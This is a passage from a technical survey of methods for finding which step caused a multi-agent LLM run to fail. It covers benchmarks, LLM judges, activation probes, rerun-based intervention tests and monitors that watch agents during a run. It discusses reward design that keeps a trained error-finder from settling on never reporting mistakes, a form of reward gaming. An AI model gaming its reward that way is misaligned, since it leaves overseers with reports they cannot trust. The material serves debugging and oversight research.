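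Rafi and colleagues also allow for failures with more than one cause. They look for the smallest set of steps that would have to be corrected together for the run to succeed. If either of two faults alone would have made the run fail, the set contains both.

Neither definition accounts for randomness. A correction may raise the chance of success from 10% to 60%, and we can't tell from the formula whether that is enough.

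### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When from runs that failed on questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two collections of research questions for AI assistants.

| | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 126 | 58 |
| Agents | Teams that a program called CaptainAgent assembled for each question | Magentic-One, a fixed team with a directing agent |
| Length | 5 to 10 steps | 5 to 130 steps |

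Each run has labels for the responsible agent and the decisive step, along with a short explanation. Three experts each labeled a third of the runs and marked the cases they were unsure about, which were 17% to 26% of each expert's share. When they reviewed one another's uncertain cases, pairs of experts disagreed on 9% to 50% of them. They discussed these cases until everyone agreed. Each expert then checked that another's labels followed the same standards.

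In many Who&When runs, several agents had made mistakes, and the experts had to choose the mistake that led most directly to the failure. The labels rest on this judgement, not on reruns with the step corrected. A step is therefore "decisive" if the experts predicted that correcting it would have made the run succeed.

### Three ways to read a log

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model as the judge. In the first, the judge reads the whole log at once and names the responsible agent and step. In the second, it reads the log one step at a time, checks whether each new action is a mistake given the log so far, and stops at the first action it judges to be one. In the third, binary search, it judges which half of the log contains the critical mistake, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step is left.

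The table gives the scores for GPT-4o in 2025, when the judge did not have the correct answer to the question.

| Method | Right agent, short runs | Right step, short runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, long runs | Tokens per long run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole log at once | 51% | 14% | 53% | 4% | 17,000 |
| Step by step | 26% | 15% | 33% | 9% | 88,000 |
| Binary search | 30% | 17% | 36% | 7% | 35,000 |

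Reading the whole log was clearly the best way to find the responsible agent. Across all the tests, including those in which the judge knew the correct answer, step-by-step reading was best at finding the responsible step, but it was right only 14% of the time on average.

To name the responsible agent, a judge needs an overview of the run that shows which contribution led to the wrong answer and which mistakes the team later repaired. But it can name the right agent without finding the step where the mistake happened. On long runs, GPT-4o chose the right agent 53% of the time and the right step 4% of the time, so in about half of these runs it blamed the right agent for the wrong step. It may also have benefited from the fact that Magentic-One's web-browsing agent was at fault more often than any other agent in the team, since a judge inclined to suspect that agent would often be right.

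Step-by-step reading gives the judge a narrower task than finding one line in a long text and reporting its number, which language models often do badly. But the judge decides on each step without seeing what comes next, so it may blame a mistake that the agent is about to correct. A single false alarm also ends the search, so a judge that wrongly flags 5% of sound steps has only a 38% chance (0.95^19) of reaching a decisive error at step 20. On the longest runs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the exact step.

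Even on short runs, the step scores are close to chance. These runs average nine steps and none has more than ten, so picking a step at random would be right at most 12% of the time. Zhang and colleagues give 19% for random guessing, which would place all three methods below chance, but that baseline looks too high.

A developer who plans to read the surrounding steps anyway may not need the exact step. On long runs, reading the whole log came within five steps of the labeled step 43% of the time, compared with 34% for step-by-step reading, and used a fifth as many tokens. Zhang and colleagues also combined the two methods, using the whole log to choose an agent and then going through only that agent's steps one at a time. This found the right step in 12% of long runs but used 149,000 tokens per run.

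### Scores in late 2026

Newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (October 2026), Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested five commercial models and seven small open ones on part of Who&When. The percentages imply test sets of 63 short runs and 28 long ones, and the counts below are based on those sizes.

| Model | Right step, short runs | Right step, long runs |
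|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% (33 of 63) | 35.7% (10 of 28) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% (32) | 35.7% (10) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% (32) | 25.0% (7) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% (29) | 39.3% (11) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% (27) | 28.6% (8) |
| Best small open model | 22.2% (14) | 10.7% (3) |

The judges apparently read step by step, since the open models' scores match the ones that Zheng and colleagues list elsewhere for that method.

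With so few runs, the ranking means little. On both short and long runs, the top score is only one run ahead of the next two. For a model that gets 11 of 28 right, the 95% confidence interval is about 24% to 58%. The improvement since GPT-4o is too large to be chance, at least on short runs, but Who&When has been public since 2025, and some of the newer models may have seen its labels in training.

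Zheng and colleagues conclude that larger models aren't consistently better at this task. That holds among the small open models, where a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters beat one with 7 billion on short runs, but not across the whole table. Every commercial model found at least twice as many of the right steps as any open model on long runs, and nearly twice as many on short runs.

### What a model's activations contain

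The small models may lack the information needed to identify the responsible step, or they may have it and fail to use it. To find out which, Zheng and colleagues looked at the models' activations, the numbers a model computes for each token at each of its layers. They fed the traces to the seven open models and saved the activations at the last token of each step. Then they trained a linear probe, a classifier that scores each step with a weighted sum of its activations, to tell the responsible step from the others. The step with the highest score is the probe's prediction.

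For every model, the probe identified the responsible step more often than any prompt did, on both short and long runs. For the largest Qwen model, the probe was right on 47.6% of short runs, compared with 14.3% for the best of three prompts, and on 28.6% of long runs, compared with 7.1%. Zheng and colleagues call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

The comparison favours the probe, because it trained on labeled runs from the benchmark while the prompted models saw no examples. The probe could have learned the labelers' habits, such as which kinds of step they usually blamed. That would raise its score even if the model's activations contained nothing about what went wrong in a particular run. Zheng and colleagues also trained a separate probe at two places in every layer and don't explain how they chose which one to report. If they picked the probe that scored best on the test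 runs, its reported scores are too high, especially for the 28 long runs.

Their second experiment gives somewhat better evidence. A language model contains many attention heads, components that control how much each earlier token influences the current one. Zheng and colleagues looked for heads that gave the most weight to the responsible step just before the model answered. On new runs, they took a vote among up to five of these heads, then altered the heads that shape the model's answer to favour the winning step. This method, which they call grafting, raised the largest Qwen model's score from 14.3% to 30.2% on short runs and from 7.1% to 10.7% on long ones. The votes come from the model's existing attention, but the researchers still needed labels to choose the heads.

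Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues relied less on labels in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). Their method, SOAP, collects the activations from every step of a set of failed runs and finds the main directions in which those activations vary. Most steps are ordinary even in a failed run, so a step that fits a chosen group of these directions poorly gets a high error score.

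By itself, this score tends to pick out steps that come too late. In one Who&When run, a wrong click at step 12 took the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agent's later attempts to recover also went wrong. Those attempts can look more like errors than the click does. SOAP therefore computes each step's final score by adding γ times a weighted average of the later steps' scores to the step's own score. The weights reflect how strongly each later step attends to the step being scored, and γ is a setting between 0 and 1.

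SOAP was tested on half of the short runs and half of the long ones. Using a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, it found the right step in 47.6% of the short test runs and 34.5% of the long ones. It used labels from another fifth of the runs to choose γ and other settings, but no labels to build the scores. So activations seem to contain usable information about the responsible step, even if the probes exaggerate how much.

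### First mistakes in longer runs

Rahman and colleagues turned their labeled software, computer-use and science runs into a benchmark called TRAVERSE, which has 1,423 runs and 44,341 steps. For each run, a judge has to find the first mistake or report that there is none. This task differs slightly from the one in Who&When, because an agent may recover from its first mistake.

The table shows how often six judges named the exact step in runs that contained a mistake.

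| Judge | Software (306 runs) | Computer use (541 runs) | Science (38 runs) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 63.2% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 27.7% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 32.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 39.5% |

Every judge found the first mistake in fewer than a third of runs, for both software and computer use. Some misses occurred because the judge reported no mistake at all, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in about two-thirds of the software runs. Other misses were close, and GPT-5.5 was within three steps of the labeled mistake in 49% of software runs and 54% of computer-use runs.

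The higher scores on science are harder to interpret. The science runs are much shorter, with a median of about ten steps when they contain a mistake, compared with 23 or 24 in the other two groups, and there are only 38 of them. The people who labeled them could also see suggestions from language models. They were told to check each step independently, but the suggestions may still have made their labels more like a model's.

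These judges are older than the commercial models that Zheng and colleagues tested, so we can't tell from the two sets of scores which benchmark is harder. TRAVERSE has far more runs, so its scores are more precise. People don't always agree on which step contains the first mistake either, and the two annotators of each run reached a kappa of 0.73.

### Training a small model to find mistakes

Rahman and colleagues also trained their own model, Scout, which has only 4 billion parameters. It reads a trace and labels every step correct or incorrect. They trained it on software and computer-use runs, and used the science runs to test whether the skill carries over to a kind of run it wasn't trained on.

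Training had two stages. The labels mark which steps are wrong but don't explain why, so the researchers first gave the runs and their labels to Gemini 3 Flash and had it write an analysis of each step. They kept an analysis only if its verdicts matched the labels exactly, and trained Scout to imitate these analyses on 1,904 runs. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, Scout wrote four analyses for each run. A formula scored them against the labels, and training made Scout more likely to produce the higher-scoring ones in each group of four.

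The scoring formula matters because most steps are correct, even in runs that go wrong. A rule that rewards only perfect analyses would almost never give a reward on a long run. Another option is to average two recalls: the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct and the share of wrong steps that it labels wrong. The researchers chose to multiply the two recalls instead. The table applies both formulas to an invented run with 26 correct steps and 4 wrong ones.

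| Scout's verdicts | Recall on correct steps | Recall on wrong steps | Average | Product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Every step is correct | 26 of 26 | 0 of 4 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One mistake caught, eight false alarms | 18 of 26 | 1 of 4 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Three mistakes caught, two false alarms | 24 of 26 | 3 of 4 | 0.84 | 0.69 |

Under the average, labeling every step correct scores higher than a poor attempt that catches one real mistake, so a model early in training could settle on never reporting a mistake. Under the product, labeling every step correct scores zero, as does labeling every step wrong.

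If none of the four analyses catches a mistake, the product is zero for all of them and Scout has nothing to learn from. The full reward for a run with a mistake is therefore 0.7 times the product, plus 0.3 if Scout correctly reports that the run contains a mistake. For a run with no mistakes, the product doesn't apply, so an analysis earns the 0.7 by labeling every step as correct.

Rahman and colleagues report that Scout locates first mistakes better than the much larger judges. They also used Scout to choose among several runs of the same task, keeping the run it gave the highest probability of being correct. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, this raised the success rate from 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.2%. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose the run gave a success rate of 84.3%. Scout's gains were smaller on software tasks (75.6% to 78.0%) and science tasks (50.1% to 53.2%).

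Scout can choose among runs by judging each one as a whole, so these gains don't show that it found the responsible step. The Terminal-Bench result comes from only 89 tasks, so 8.4 percentage points is seven or eight tasks. Most of the runs used to train Scout came from the same benchmark, and they may include other agents' attempts at some of those tasks. On software tasks, a single attempt by Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded 76.8% of the time, only slightly less often than the runs Scout selected.

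### Searching along dependencies

Other researchers leave the model unchanged and organise its search for the responsible step. Rafi and colleagues' FALAT works in four stages, which the git run can illustrate. In that run, a command at step 2 left the agent outside the repository, and the agent set up a branch at step 6.

FALAT first outlines how the task should go, using the task description, the agents' roles and tools, and the wrong final output. It leaves out the steps in between because a step can look reasonable in light of an earlier mistake. For the git task, the outline might require the agent to confirm that it is inside the repository before building anything. FALAT then summarises the trace in blocks, at two levels of detail, and lists as suspicious any step that affected the outcome, departed from the outline, or shows a mismatch between the agent's reasoning, action and result.

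Next, FALAT labels how each suspicious step relates to the later ones. When the agent set up the branch at step 6, it relied on its belief from step 2 that it was in the repository, so FALAT labels step 6 a "follow-up" and moves the blame back to step 2. FALAT drops a step from the list if a later step corrected its mistake or if no later step used its result, and keeps a step that introduces a new error.

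In the third stage, FALAT takes the three strongest candidates and checks whether each one introduced an error or inherited it, and whether correcting it would have produced the right outcome. It picks the earliest candidate that passes. It then compares this choice with the steps up to two places before and after it, arguing for and against each, and switches if a neighbour looks more likely to be responsible. The model makes all these judgments by reasoning about the trace, without rerunning anything.

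EMFA, the method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), starts at the step where the failure becomes visible and works back through the steps whose results fed into it. It then goes through those steps in order and marks where an error enters, is passed on, changes or gets corrected. A separate search looks for loops in which the agents repeat themselves without progress, because a loop may not have a clear chain of information leading back to its cause. Each search proposes at most two steps, and the model judges which one would have saved the run if corrected.

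| Method | Model | Right step, short runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| FALAT | MiniMax 2.5 | 46.0% | 25.9% |
| FALAT | DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.0% | 29.1% |
| EMFA | GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% |

These scores cover all 184 runs in Who&When. For comparison, AgenTracer, a model trained for failure attribution, scored 37.3% on short runs and 20.7% on long ones. EMFA leads FALAT by four percentage points on short runs. The lead appears to be 12 points in Liao and colleagues' own comparison because they list only the DeepSeek version of FALAT.

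With EMFA, GPT-4o did about as well as newer commercial models that simply read the log. When Liao and colleagues removed the loop search and let GPT-4o pick the candidates directly, keeping only the final check, it found the right step in 29.4% of short runs and 19.0% of long ones. The loop search added about 17 points on short runs but less than two on long ones.

In FALAT, the summaries contributed more to accuracy than the dependency labels that connect the steps. Rafi and colleagues removed one component at a time, using GPT-5.4-Mini. On short runs, accuracy fell by 10.3 points without the summaries and by 4.7 without the dependency labels. On long runs, it fell by 5.0 and 3.4 points. Removing the outline of how the task should go lowered accuracy by 5.5 points on short runs and made no real difference on long ones.

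Part of EMFA's advantage may be specific to this benchmark. EMFA's rules for dividing responsibility, for instance between the agent that wrote a plan and the one that carried it out, can raise its score by matching the experts' conventions. On short runs, EMFA also scored about ten points lower with three newer open models than with GPT-4o, which suggests that its design may suit GPT-4o in particular. Neither team tried its method with the strongest commercial models, so it isn't clear how much structure would still help them.

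### How far to trust the labels

A score on Who&When measures agreement with the experts who labeled its runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* marked the step where the error first entered in 88 of those runs, without using the existing labels. That step matched the label in 40 runs, came earlier in 37 and came later in 11. A judge that always chose this study's step would therefore match the labels in only 45% of these runs, slightly below the best methods' current scores on Who&When.

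In the 37 earlier cases, the gap was typically three steps. Usually the team's plan or its list of facts already contained the wrong assumption, and the step the experts labeled acted on it. Both labels can be reasonable, because the study looked for where the error began and the experts looked for the step whose correction would have saved the run. But if correcting the plan would also have saved the run, the plan is the right label under the benchmark's rule of taking the earliest decisive error.

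The conflict is sharper in the 11 later cases. In most of them, the labeled step was a real mistake, but the agents repaired it and a different mistake caused the failure. Such a label fits only the literal reading of the definition, in which even a repaired mistake can be decisive. The study reports a hand check of these 11 cases but not of the other origins, which Claude chose, so it doesn't show that 48 of the labels are wrong.

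The long runs have another problem that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the trace. In 26 of the 58, a content filter stopped the directing agent, and in 25 of those the harness then produced the final answer. The experts blamed an agent other than the directing one in 21 of the 25, usually the web-browsing agent. A method that learns to pick the browsing agent will score well on these runs, even if the developer should be looking at the filter. Leaving out all 26 would reduce the long half of the benchmark to 32 runs, so each run would count for about three percentage points.

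Those labels could still be right despite the crash. If the browsing agent had found the right page early, the team might have finished before anything triggered the filter, or the filter might have stopped the run anyway. To find out, someone would have to correct the labeled step and let the agents continue from there.

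## Testing a suspected cause by running the workflow again

Reading a trace can only suggest which step caused a failure. To test a suspected step, a developer replays the run with that step corrected, lets the agent continue from there, and checks whether the run now succeeds.

One successful rerun proves little, because the agent might have succeeded without the correction. Suppose a rerun has a 30% chance of success from any step, with nothing corrected. If a developer changes five steps that didn't cause the failure, one at a time, and reruns the task once after each change, the chance of at least one success is 83% (1 − 0.7^5). The developer would then blame the wrong step. A single failed rerun is also weak evidence, because even if a correction raises the chance of success to 80%, one rerun in five still fails.

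### The effect of a step

Let h be the history before the suspect step, a the agent's original action, and a′ the corrected one. The effect of correcting the step is P(success | h, a′) − P(success | h, a). To estimate it, a developer needs two sets of reruns from the same point, one with the corrected action and one with the original. In both sets, the agent chooses its own actions after that step.

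Suppose 8 of 10 corrected reruns succeed, compared with 3 of 10 unchanged ones. The estimated effect is 50 percentage points, but chance could still explain it. If the correction had no effect, the 11 successes would be equally likely to fall in any of 167,960 arrangements among the 20 reruns. In 11,720 of these, or 7.0%, one of the two groups has at least eight successes. Fisher's exact test uses this calculation and gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. With the same proportions in 20 reruns of each kind (16 successes against 6), p falls to 0.004. Detecting smaller effects takes many more reruns. By the earlier sample-size formula, distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 30% one takes about 90 reruns of each kind.

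*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) scores models by this difference. Its agents handle refunds, recalls and damage reports in a simulated online shop. Another model reads a failed run and proposes a different action for one step. The software restores the shop to its state before that step, then continues the run five times with the new action and five times with the original.

In one 44-step run, the agent's only fault was a missing or incomplete email to a customer, which it had sent at step 43. With the original email, one of five reruns succeeded. Nine of 13 models proposed a new email at that step. Seven of the new emails succeeded in all five reruns, and the other two succeeded in four of five. Another model changed the amount of a refund at step 42, and successes fell from three of five reruns to none, an effect of −60 percentage points. With five reruns of each version, the difference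 between five successes and one has a p-value of 0.048, and the difference between four and one has a p-value of 0.21.

The unchanged reruns have to start from the suspect step, because the chance of recovery depends on the starting point. In this example, an agent that resumes after step 42 writes the email again, while one that resumes after step 43 has already sent the bad one. Across all 62 failed runs in the benchmark, 27.7% of reruns from randomly chosen steps succeeded with nothing corrected. The published figures imply that 4.5% of unchanged reruns succeeded from the steps chosen by Grok 4.7, the highest-scoring model. Its corrections raised this to 55.8%, an effect of 51.3 percentage points.

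### Redrawing a step instead of correcting it

A developer who doesn't know the right action can sample a new one from the same model. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) holds the earlier steps fixed, resamples the suspect action, and lets the run continue. If the failure rate drops, the original action may have contributed to the failure.

But redrawing an early step also redraws every step after it. In the git run, starting again from step 1 gives the agent another chance to get step 2 right, so step 1 would seem to matter even if it was harmless. Shah therefore blames the last step where redrawing still makes a statistically detectable difference, since redrawing later steps no longer rescues the run.

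Steps can also cause a failure jointly. Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. In a run where both went wrong, redrawing either one while holding the other fixed lowers the chance of failure from 100% to 30%, a drop of 70 points. The two drops add up to 140 points, but redrawing both steps lowers the chance of failure by only 91 points, to 9%. Shah divides the 91 points using the Shapley value, which averages a step's contribution over every combination of the other steps being fixed or redrawn, so each step gets 45.5 points. Shah's software came close to this answer in an artificial test with known causes, but the paper doesn't measure its accuracy on real agent failures.

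### AgenTracer

Reruns can also supply training data for a model that reads traces. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected runs from six multi-agent systems on coding, mathematics and general assistant tasks. For each failed run, the model DeepSeek-R1 proposed a small correction to each step in order. The software applied each correction and regenerated the rest of the run. The first step whose correction led to success became the label for that run.

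The researchers also created examples by corrupting one action in a successful run and letting the system continue. If the run then failed, they labeled the corrupted step as the decisive error. The two methods produced more than 2,000 labeled runs.

Each label rests on one rerun, without any unchanged reruns for comparison. Because the search stops at the first success, lucky reruns push the labels towards early steps. If reruns succeed 7% of the time after a change that fixes nothing, the search has a 48% chance of stopping before it reaches a decisive error at step 10. That rate is plausible, since Canale and Soulis report that unguided reruns repaired 6.9% of the failures in *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a study of multi-agent debugging. The injected faults have a similar problem, since a run that succeeded once may fail the next time even if the corrupted action did no harm.

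Zhang, Wang and colleagues used these labels to train AgenTracer-8B, a version of the open model Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning. Half of the reward was for naming the right agent. The other half was for naming a step close to the labelled one, and shrank as exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance in steps. An answer with the right agent scored 0.80 out of 1 if its step was one off, and 0.51 if it was three off.

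In Who&When tests that withheld the correct answers, training raised AgenTracer-8B's accuracy at naming the exact step from 5.6% to 37.3% on short runs and from 3.4% to 20.7% on long ones. It was then about as accurate as Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, which scored 38.8% and 19.0%. The difference on long runs was a single run, 12 correct against 11. AgenTracer-8B had a clearer lead on some of the researchers' own test runs, such as mathematics problems (57.6% against 46.0%), but the labels for those runs came from the same procedure as its training data and may have the same biases.

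The researchers also gave AgenTracer-8B's written diagnoses to three multi-agent systems, which used them in their next attempts. Over three rounds, performance rose by between 4.8% and 14.2%, depending on the system and the task. Two older methods, in which GPT-4.1 criticised the run, helped less or made results worse. The gains suggest the diagnoses were useful, but a diagnosis that names the wrong step can still help by giving general advice. Some of the gain may also have come from trying again, and measuring how much would require a comparison with attempts that received no feedback.

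### Editing a message and resuming

Developers can run the same kind of test by hand. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes AGDebugger, a tool that saves every agent's state before each message. A developer can return to an earlier message, edit it and resume the run from there. The tool keeps the old run and displays the new one beside it as a branch.

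Fourteen people with language model experience took part in a study of AGDebugger. Six of them looked for errors in two failed runs. They spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before they edited anything, and their descriptions of the errors were no better than those they wrote with a simpler tool that didn't let them go back. The other eight received a list of known errors and had 30 minutes to steer a failed run to the correct answer. Only two succeeded, although participants rated the ability to go back and edit 4.9 out of 5.

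The eight participants made 24 edits, 14 of which added more specific instructions. One task asked how many at-bats the Yankee with the most walks in the 1977 season had that year. A participant told the web-browsing agent to sort the team's table by walks and read the first row, instead of asking it to find the player. The two participants who succeeded had both edited messages near the start of the run. Later edits often had no obvious effect, perhaps because the agents' input still included a long history of earlier messages.

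Participants were often unsure whether an edit had worked, since the agents might have behaved differently even without it. Epperson and colleagues suggest running the workflow several times with the same edit. Measuring the edit's effect would also require rerunning the workflow from the same message without the edit.

A more recent tool, *AgentStepper* (2026), lets developers inspect and change the runs of software engineering agents in a similar way. Connecting it to three existing agents required editing 39 to 42 lines of code in each.

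### DoVer

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts AGDebugger to work without a person. It first divides a failed run into attempts, each beginning when the agents make a new plan. A language model then proposes a cause for each attempt's failure and writes an edit to test it. The edit changes either the overall plan or an instruction from the directing agent to another agent. DoVer tests each edit three times, each time restoring the saved state, making the edit and letting the agents continue.

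Testing each attempt separately accounts for failures that could be fixed in more than one way. For example, an agent team might first scroll through a website without finding a page, then make a new plan and misuse the site's calendar. Correcting either attempt could be enough to fix the run.

DoVer counts a proposed cause as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed. If fewer succeed, it checks whether the agents carried out the edit in at least two reruns. If they did, the cause is partly validated when those reruns made substantial progress towards the answer, and refuted otherwise. All other cases are inconclusive. The table shows the results for Magentic-One.

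| Tasks | Causes tested | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| GAIA, all levels | 99 | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |

The edited reruns succeeded 17.6% of the time on the first two sets of tasks and 27.5% on the third. On mathematics problems, with a different agent framework, they succeeded 49% of the time. On the GAIA tasks from all levels, Ma and colleagues also tried two methods that gave the system feedback only after its final answer. Neither solved any of the 26 failed tasks.

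The "validated" label is weaker evidence than it suggests, because the rule doesn't require comparing edited reruns with unchanged ones. If unchanged reruns succeeded 30% of the time, an edit with no effect would still pass the two-out-of-three test 22% of the time. At a 10% success rate, it would pass 3% of the time. The tasks are hard, so the true rate may be closer to 10%.

A "refuted" cause could also be real. The new run may fail because of a second fault, or because the correction was poor even though it was made at the right step. Some refutations are convincing, though. In one run, the proposed cause was that the web-browsing agent had failed to find a data file. The agent had already opened the file, and telling it to do so again made no difference.

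Some inconclusive cases revealed problems that changing the instructions could not fix. One edit told the web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for doing so. Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, after which DoVer solved three of the GAIA tasks that had been inconclusive.

### Comparing actions across repeated runs

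If a task fails only some of the time, a developer can rerun it from the start without correcting anything and look for actions that are more common in failed runs. Programmers use a similar method, spectrum-based fault localisation, to find lines of code that run more often in failed tests. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduces FAMAS, a system that applies this method to agents. FAMAS reruns a failed task 20 times and uses a language model to group actions with the same meaning, so that two differently worded searches can count as one action.

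FAMAS starts from the Kulczynski2 formula, which scores an action's suspiciousness as ½ × [f/F + f/(f + s)], where F is the number of failed runs, f is the number of failed runs that contain the action, and s is the number of successful runs that contain it. The score is the average of the share of failed runs that contain the action and the share of runs containing the action that failed. The table uses invented counts for 21 runs, 12 of which failed.

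| Action | Failed runs with it (of 12) | Successful runs with it (of 9) | Suspiciousness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Makes a new plan after finding nothing | 10 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Searches with a vague query | 10 | 2 | 0.83 |
| Makes an initial plan | 12 | 9 | 0.79 |

The vague query's score is ½ × (10/12 + 10/12), or 0.83. Suppose the vague query causes the failures but happened to return the right page in two runs. The new plan still gets the highest score, although it is only a reaction to the failed search. The initial plan scores almost as high as the query, despite appearing in every run. The scores measure association, so they can't separate a cause from a consequence of the same fault. An intervention could, because replacing the query should raise the success rate, while removing the new plan should not.

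Ge and colleagues add factors for how often an action repeats within a run and how typical it is of the agent. With these factors, FAMAS identified the responsible action in 23.8% of the short runs in Who&When and 41.4% of the long ones. The score on long runs is high compared with those of methods that read a single trace. But FAMAS names a group of similar actions, which may cover several steps, and this can be easier than naming the exact step.

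When every run of a task fails, s is zero for every action, so the formula reduces to ½ × (f/F + 1) and ranks actions only by how common they are. FAMAS is also slow, taking an average of 38 minutes for each short run and 248 minutes for each long one. Using 5 reruns instead of 20 lowered the number of correctly identified actions from 54 out of 184 to an average of 46.

### Restoring the state before the suspect step

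An intervention test is valid only if the agent resumes from the same state as in the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found that copies restored from a saved state can differ from the original run even when they all agree with one another. They used a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, with a fixed program in place of a language model. They saved the environment at 24 points and restored each saved state five times. The five copies always agreed, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

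The saved state omitted the current position in the random number sequence that decided when a tool would fail. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that too, every restored copy matched the original run. The mismatches never changed whether the task succeeded in this experiment, and the researchers did not measure how such mismatches would affect a language model. They recommend comparing restored copies with the original run before drawing conclusions from an edit, because comparing the copies only with one another would not have revealed the problem.

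Some effects outside the agent's own files are impossible to undo. Epperson and colleagues give the example of an email an agent has already sent. AGDebugger restores the address and scroll position of a web page, but it can't restore the state of the website's servers. Canale and Soulis avoid the problem by simulating the whole shop, and Shah avoids it by using imitation tools.

*Chronicle* (2026) offers a partial solution by supplying recorded results for some model and tool calls while running new code for the rest. A developer can then test a change to the software around a refund without issuing the refund again. But as with exact replay, a recorded result is only useful if the new run makes an equivalent request.

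*CausalFlow* (2026) runs the corrected version for coding and mathematics tasks. For web-browsing tasks, where a rerun isn't possible, it uses a language model to predict whether the correction would have worked. Such a prediction may help in choosing what to test, but it has the same weakness as any other judgement based on reading the trace.

### Corrections that give away the answer

A correction can make a run succeed by supplying the answer instead of repairing the mistake. If a developer replaces any step of the baseball task with "the player had 519 at-bats", the agents will probably answer correctly. Every step would then look decisive, and choosing the earliest decisive step would mean blaming step 1.

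This is a particular concern for AgenTracer's labels, because the model that wrote the corrections was given the correct solution. It was told to fix only the local error without revealing the full solution, but a partial hint could still be enough. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) also points out that these corrections depend on knowing the solution.

To limit the information a correction gives the agent, Canale and Soulis require it to be a single action, and the software removes free-text explanations, such as the reason for a refund, before carrying it out. The action can still contain part of the answer, such as the correct amount. But corrections that only made the agent read something it had skipped had an average effect of 41.1 points, close to the 46.5 points for corrections that redid the faulty action. This comparison is rough because the two kinds of correction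 applied to different mixes of runs.

Another safeguard is to give the same hint at a step that nobody suspects. If the hint works equally well there, its success at the suspected step is weak evidence that this step caused the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that REFLECT, another method based on reruns, includes tests of this kind.

### The cost of testing every step

The failed runs in Canale and Soulis's benchmark average 66 steps. Testing every step of such a run with ten corrected and ten unchanged reruns would take 1,320 reruns. Because the reruns start at different points, they would average about half the length of a full run, so together they would take about as many steps as 660 full runs. Testing only three suspected steps would take 60 reruns. A judge that usually gets within a few steps of the cause can therefore save many reruns, even if it rarely identifies the exact step.

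## Monitoring agents that watch a run in progress

Reruns can identify a cause only after a run has failed. To catch mistakes while the agent can still correct them, many developers have a second program or agent watch the run. This monitor reads the steps as they happen, compares them with the task, and flags or interrupts the run if something looks wrong. Huo and colleagues recommend automated alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls, repeated failed steps and odd reasoning, because many faults show up in the trace before they do damage.

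Monitoring a run in progress is harder than judging a finished one. At step k, a monitor has only the first k steps and can't see how the run ends. It also has little time to catch an error. In the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was one step. Suppose a monitor detects every mistake in the steps it inspects, but inspects only every fifth step, just before the harness carries out the agent's action. If each error locks in one step later, the monitor will inspect either the error step or the lock-in step only 40% of the time.

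### Progress ledgers and supervising agents

Magentic-One, the agent team that produced the long runs in Who&When, has an early form of monitoring built in. Its directing agent keeps running notes, called ledgers, to plan, track progress and recover from errors (*Magentic-One*, 2024). If the team makes no progress for several rounds in a row, the directing agent reflects on the failure and writes a new plan (*Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents*, 2025).

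This can catch a team that is stuck, but not one that is working steadily on the wrong thing. The agent in the git run wrote web pages for 16 steps without an error, which would probably have counted as progress. The directing agent is also checking its own plan, so a false assumption in the plan can distort its view of progress.

*Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces SupervisorAgent, a separate agent that monitors a run in progress. Having a language model review every step would be expensive, so a simple filter calls SupervisorAgent only when it detects an explicit error, repetitive behaviour (such as repeatedly paging down through a website instead of searching it) or a very long tool result.

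When the filter fires, the supervisor receives the overall task, the agent's part of it, the agent's recent actions and a summary of the latest step. If the problem is repetition, it also receives a record of what all the agents have done. The supervisor can then let the agent continue, add a hint, replace the tool result with a corrected or shorter version, or ask another agent to verify the facts.

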